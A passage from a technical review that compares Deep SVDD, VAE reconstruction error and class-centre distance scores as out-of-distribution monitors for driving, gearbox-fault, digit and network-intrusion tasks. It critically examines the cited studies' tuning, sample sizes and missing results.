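where $n$ is the number of in-distribution test inputs. Adding this constant shifts the whole curve to the right, which lowers the AUROC by about the same amount. With δ = 0.01, the correction is 0.015 for 10,000 test inputs, 0.048 for 1,000 and 0.15 for 100. A measured AUROC of 0.90 on only 100 familiar images therefore becomes a corrected value of about 0.75.

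Novello and colleagues used simulation to compute a tighter bound. On OpenOOD, a benchmark of detectors for image classifiers, it lowered the AUROC by 0.8 to 2 percentage points at δ = 0.01. Many new methods' reported improvements over older ones are smaller than that. The corrections were larger and more variable on ADBench, a collection of anomaly detection datasets, because many of its test sets are small.

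The correction applies only to the false alarm rate. It does not account for chance in the sample of OOD inputs, differences between training runs, or kinds of OOD input that were not in the test. It lowers all methods' results by similar amounts, so it rarely changes their ranking. It is most useful for certifying that a monitor reaches a required level of performance.

### Deep SVDD and a VAE on the braking task

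The networks in Cai and Koutsoukos's two detectors both had four convolutional layers of the same sizes and trained on the same 8,160 images. The Deep SVDD network started as an autoencoder and then trained for another 250 passes through the data with the distance loss. It used the ELU activation function, which levels off at −1 for very negative inputs. This nonzero limit can act as a bias, so it could in principle have let the network collapse, but the network's scores still separated the rainy frames from the others.

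In the test runs, the rain setting started between 0 and 10 and then rose by 0.1 to 0.5 per frame for about 80 frames. It passed 20 in 92 of the 200 runs and stayed below 20 in the rest. The scores of in-distribution and OOD frames overlapped less for Deep SVDD than for the VAE. This is the most direct comparison in the paper because it uses one score per frame and no alarm rule. Cai and Koutsoukos consider some overlap inevitable, since an OOD frame at a setting of 21 looks almost the same as an in-distribution frame at 19.

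Combining several p-values in a martingale reduced the overlap for both detectors, but the VAE's martingale values for familiar and unfamiliar inputs still overlapped by about 32%. If both sets of values followed bell curves of equal width, this would mean an AUROC of about 0.92 and a catch rate of 37% at ε = 1%. The paper's figure numbers are one lower in the text than in the captions, so readers can easily mistake the 32% for the overlap of single-frame scores, which must have been larger.

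A frame-by-frame alarm on the VAE's martingale would therefore make many mistakes. The complete detectors, which also use evidence from earlier frames, did much better. Cai and Koutsoukos tried two settings for each number of reconstructions or window length, and no setting missed a rainy run:

| Detector | First setting: false alarms, delay | Second setting: false alarms, delay |
|---|---|---|
| VAE, 5 reconstructions | 2, 17.9 frames | 0, 19.8 frames |
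| VAE, 10 reconstructions | 0, 18.7 frames | 0, 19.3 frames |
| VAE, 20 reconstructions | 2, 17.6 frames | 0, 18.5 frames |
| Deep SVDD, window of 10 | 1, 14.4 frames | 0, 17.8 frames |
| Deep SVDD, window of 15 | 2, 13.5 frames | 0, 15.4 frames |
| Deep SVDD, window of 20 | 1, 12.0 frames | 0, 13.3 frames |

Among the settings without errors, the average delay was 13 to 18 frames for Deep SVDD and 18 to 20 for the VAE. The fastest settings of each differ by about five frames, or a quarter of a second. At 97 km/h the car covers about 7 m in that time, which matters when it has 100 m to stop. But the rain level rises by at most 9 points in 18 frames, so the distance estimate is usually still good when either method raises an alarm.

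Longer windows gave shorter delays because the alarm level rose more slowly than the amount of evidence in the window. With ten frames and a level of 14, all the p-values must fall to about 0.02 to raise an alarm, while with twenty frames and a level of 17, they only need to fall to about 0.05. The longer window can therefore react to weaker signs of rain, provided that they last.

The alarm rule also strongly affects the delay. Deep SVDD used a sliding window, while the VAE used CUSUM. Changing the Deep SVDD window from 10 to 20 and the level from 14 to 17 shortened its delay by more than four frames, nearly as much as the difference in delay between the two detectors. The experiment therefore cannot establish how much of that difference comes from the scores. A fairer test would use one VAE reconstruction per frame and apply the same sliding window to the resulting p-values.

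The settings are another source of doubt, because Cai and Koutsoukos apparently tuned them on the same 200 runs, including the rainy ones. For Deep SVDD with a window of ten frames, a level of 12 gave one false alarm, 14 gave no errors, and 15 missed one rainy run. A developer with no rainy recordings would have to choose the level from normal drives alone, with little margin for error. The choice was a little easier with windows of 15 and 20 frames, where two neighbouring levels each gave no errors.

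Even zero false alarms in 108 normal runs is limited evidence. If the runs were independent and the settings had been fixed beforehand, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 2.7% per run, with 95% confidence. These runs total only about 12.5 minutes of driving, so they cannot rule out a false alarm every four minutes. Under the same assumptions, the true miss rate could be as high as 3.2% despite zero misses in 92 rainy runs.

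### Real driving data and painted lines

Cai and Koutsoukos repeated the comparison on recordings from a Ford research car. The monitored network estimates changes in the car's heading from camera images taken seven times a second. They trained on 3,556 images from one drive in cloudy weather, which included a freeway, overpasses and bridges, and calibrated on another 889 from the same drive. The OOD data came from a second drive, through a residential area in sunny weather. The test used 50 normal and 50 OOD 20-second runs.

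Neither detector raised a false alarm. Deep SVDD detected every OOD run in all six of its main settings, with average delays of 10.1 to 12.7 frames. The VAE did the same in five of its six settings, with delays of 10.8 to 12.2 frames, and missed one run in the sixth. An 11-frame delay is about 1.6 seconds at this frame rate. Deep SVDD's advantage in the braking experiment therefore almost disappeared on real images.

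This test was probably too easy to show which score is better. The weather, the type of road and the drive all changed together, so a detector could succeed by responding to any of them. Cai and Koutsoukos name the source of the out-of-distribution runs but not of the normal runs. If the normal runs came from the training drive, they contained near-copies of training images.

The low alarm levels fit this explanation. The lowest Deep SVDD level was 4, compared with at least 12 in the braking experiment. With a window of ten and independent p-values, about four of the 7,000 normal frames should exceed that level by chance, and dependence between frames usually adds more, yet none of the normal runs raised an alarm. A stronger test would use normal runs from a new drive on a similar road in similar weather.

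The painted-line test from the last section uses deliberate attacks. The monitored network learned to steer, accelerate and brake from 14 hours of human driving in the CARLA simulator. Cai and Koutsoukos trained the detectors on 506 images without painted lines and calibrated them on 127. They then ran 105 attacks on a right-hand corner, varying the position and angle of the lines.

The detectors caught all 105 attacks with both scores, so this result does not favour either one. The paper gives no false alarm count for ordinary runs of this controller, which matters because a detector that always raised an alarm would also catch every attack. It shows only one run without an attack, in which the detector outputs stayed low.

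The attackers also designed the lines to fool the controller, not the monitor. An attacker who knew about the monitor could look for patterns that mislead the controller while keeping the distance or reconstruction error low. Cai and Koutsoukos leave such adaptive attacks to future work, so the 105 detections are not evidence that the monitor would detect them.

### Reconstruction error and distance to a class centre

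In a second comparison, Cai and colleagues used the same VAE to compute the reconstruction error and the distance to the centre of the predicted class, which they introduced in this 2022 work. The difference between the two results therefore cannot come from different training runs or network designs.

One task was to identify faults in a gearbox from the vibrations of its output shaft. The network learned to distinguish normal operation from five types of fault under a low load. Vibrations recorded under a high load served as the OOD data. The fault types stayed the same, but the change in load reduced the classifier's accuracy from 99.1% to 60.5%, so a monitor would have been very useful. The other task was the test with six known and four unknown handwritten digits. The AUROC values were:

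| Test | Error, one sample | Distance, one sample | Error, several | Distance, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox under high load | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.581 | 0.698 |
| Unknown digits, ordinary VAE loss | 0.852 | 0.874 | 0.878 | 0.870 |
| Unknown digits, σ-VAE loss | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.879 | 0.805 |

Distance was clearly better than reconstruction error on the gearbox, but neither score worked well. If the scores for familiar and OOD inputs follow bell curves of equal width, distance's AUROC of 0.690 means catching about 17% of the OOD inputs at a 5% false alarm rate, and reconstruction error's 0.573 means catching about 8%. A monitor based on either score would raise no alarm for most high-load inputs, although the classifier gets about four in ten of them wrong. A heavier load may mainly exaggerate vibrations that the autoencoder can already reproduce, which would explain the weak reconstruction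 score, but the experiment does not test this.

On the digits, whether distance or reconstruction error does better depends on the VAE's loss and the number of samples. With the ordinary loss, distance is ahead by 0.022 for one sample but behind by 0.008 for several, which is best read as a tie. With the σ-VAE's weighting, distance is behind by more than 0.07 in both cases.

Chance could also account for the smaller differences. If the test used all 10,000 images of the standard test set, sampling alone would typically move an AUROC near 0.87 by about 0.004. Retraining the network or choosing a different six digits could move it further, but the paper reports no repeated training runs. Chong and colleagues found that differences of almost 0.02 between versions of Deep SVDD were within the variation between runs. A gap of 0.022 from one network is therefore weak evidence, while the gearbox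 gap of 0.117 is harder to attribute to chance.

The choice of autoencoder can matter as much as the type of score. In their 2021 work on adversarial autoencoders, Cai and colleagues used only reconstruction error and reached an AUROC of 0.682 on the gearbox, almost the same as the VAE's distance score. On unknown digits they reached 0.943, well above all the values in the table. The comparison is rough because the two studies differ in their networks and perhaps in their choice of known digits. Still, changing the autoencoder raised the AUROC of reconstruction error on the gearbox by about 0.11, nearly as much as switching from reconstruction error to distance.

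The 2021 study compared averaging the errors of ten reconstructions of each input with combining their p-values in a martingale. The martingale did better on house numbers and the gearbox and worse on handwritten digits and small photographs, by at most 0.011. The choice of combination rule therefore had little effect for separate images. This result doesn't apply to the braking runs, where the rules also combine evidence over time.

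### Network intrusions and missing results

The 2022 study also tested both scores on network traffic from a Wi-Fi video doorbell. Each measurement has 115 features, such as the size and number of data packets. The training data contained normal traffic and attacks by the BASHLITE family of malware. The OOD data came from another family, Mirai. Both scores, with and without the σ-VAE's weighting, detected all 50 Mirai sequences and raised no false alarm in 50 sequences of the familiar kinds.

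Every method was perfect on this task, so the results cannot show which is better. With 50 sequences in each group, the true error rates could also be up to about 6%. In a related test, Cai and colleagues trained the VAE on normal traffic alone and used it to detect both kinds of attack. The reconstruction score again made no errors, and an earlier deep autoencoder had also made none on the same dataset. They report no distance result for this test.

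A second dataset, IoTID20, should have been more informative because it contains more kinds of attack, but its AUROC values are missing from the tables. The table that Cai and colleagues cite for them contains the doorbell counts instead. They write that the σ-VAE improved the reconstruction score and made the distance score worse on IoTID20, as it did on the digits. This supports the digit result on the effect of the σ-VAE, but doesn't show which score was better or by how much.

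The scores can be ranked on only two tasks in the study, the gearbox and the digits. Distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better on one, and on the other the better score depends on the training loss. The braking task has no class centres, so the scores can't be compared on it.

### Comparisons across many datasets

Škvára and colleagues studied why papers on anomaly detection so often contradict each other. They used 40 tabular datasets, whose inputs are short lists of measurements, and six image datasets. For each method and dataset, they tried up to 100 random combinations of settings. They ran most experiments on five different splits of the data and trained almost 1.4 million models in total.

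The image tasks fall into two groups by the kind of anomaly: statistical anomalies, which lie where normal data are rare, and semantic anomalies, which have unusual content but otherwise look ordinary. If the normal images show birds, mostly against the sky, a bird on grass is a statistical anomaly because the large green background is rare. An aeroplane in the sky is a semantic anomaly because most of the picture looks like a normal image. By this division, heavy rain in the braking experiment is closer to a statistical anomaly, and an unfamiliar vehicle on a familiar road is closer to a semantic one.

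They also chose the settings in two ways. In one, they had some anomalies in the validation data and kept the settings with the best AUROC. In the other, they had only normal validation data and kept the deep model with the lowest average score on them. The table gives the places of the VAE and Deep SVDD when all methods are ordered by average rank:

| Data | Number of methods | Anomalies available: VAE, Deep SVDD | Normal data only: VAE, Deep SVDD |
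|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | 24 | 2nd, 22nd | 10th, 20th |
| Images, statistical anomalies | 12 | 2nd, 5th | 2nd, 10th |
| Images, semantic anomalies | 12 | 2nd, 7th | 9th, 1st |

The VAE does better in five of the six cases. The exception is the last case, which is relevant to monitoring because developers often have no examples of the unfamiliar content their monitor should catch. In that case, the top five methods all used distances or a boundary around the normal data, including nearest neighbours applied to a VAE's codes, and the VAE itself came ninth.

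When anomalies were unavailable for choosing settings, Deep SVDD rose from seventh to first, probably because the other methods lost more performance and not necessarily because it improved. Choosing settings without anomalies normally makes a method worse. Picking the settings with the lowest score is a problem for both methods. The lowest reconstruction error favours an autoencoder with a large code, which may copy anomalies too, and the smallest distance favours a Deep SVDD network close to collapse. A developer should not choose settings this way, so the ranks for normal data only may understate what either score can do.

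The semantic result also comes from just two image collections, small photographs and house numbers, in which one class at a time served as the normal data. Differences between neighbouring places in the table are often too small to be significant. The VAE could use several kinds of score, including one that corrects the reconstruction error for how the decoder stretches space, so its rank does not reflect reconstruction error alone. Despite these limits, the study is strong evidence against general claims about which method is better, because the answer changed with the type of data, the type of anomaly and the information available for tuning.

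Novello and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from ADBench, where no method was provably better than the others. Their OpenOOD results also show how much a distance score depends on its definition. These scores use the hidden activations of a classifier, the numbers inside the network just before its final decision. The classifiers had learned to sort small photographs into 10 classes (CIFAR-10) or 100 (CIFAR-100), or larger ones into 200 (ImageNet-200). The "near" OOD images resemble the training images more than the "far" ones do. Before correction, the AUROC values were:

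| Score | CIFAR-10 near, far | CIFAR-100 near, far | ImageNet-200 near, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance to class centres | 0.867, 0.902 | 0.588, 0.701 | 0.625, 0.749 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.907, 0.931 | 0.803, 0.823 | 0.818, 0.935 |
| ViM | 0.885, 0.931 | 0.748, 0.821 | 0.788, 0.915 |
| Low confidence in the predicted class | 0.877, 0.910 | 0.804, 0.776 | 0.833, 0.902 |

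The distance to nearest neighbours worked better than the distance to class centres in all six tests, and its AUROC was about 0.2 higher on the near tests with 100 and 200 classes. With that many classes, a centre and one shared covariance matrix may describe the activations poorly. A version that combined Mahalanobis distances from several layers did even worse in every test, so adding more activations does not necessarily help.

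ViM is the score in this group most like a reconstruction score. It measures how much of an activation vector lies outside the main directions of the training data, which is the reconstruction error of a linear autoencoder, and combines this with the classifier's outputs. It fell between the two distance scores in five of the six tests and practically tied with nearest neighbours in the other. The classifier's confidence, in the last row, needs no second model and beat the distance to class centres in all six tests, so it is worth including as a baseline when monitoring a classifier. This baseline isn't available for the braking network, which has no class probabilities.

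The 2026 results from earlier sections are just as mixed. Scoring inputs by the density of codes worked far better than using reconstruction error in *Modeling Normal Is All You Need*, while distance and error performed about equally well in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in NSL-KDD Using β-VAE*. Di Salvo and colleagues gained 0.044 in average AUROC just by reweighting reconstruction errors, twice the single-sample difference between distance and error on the digits with the ordinary VAE loss.
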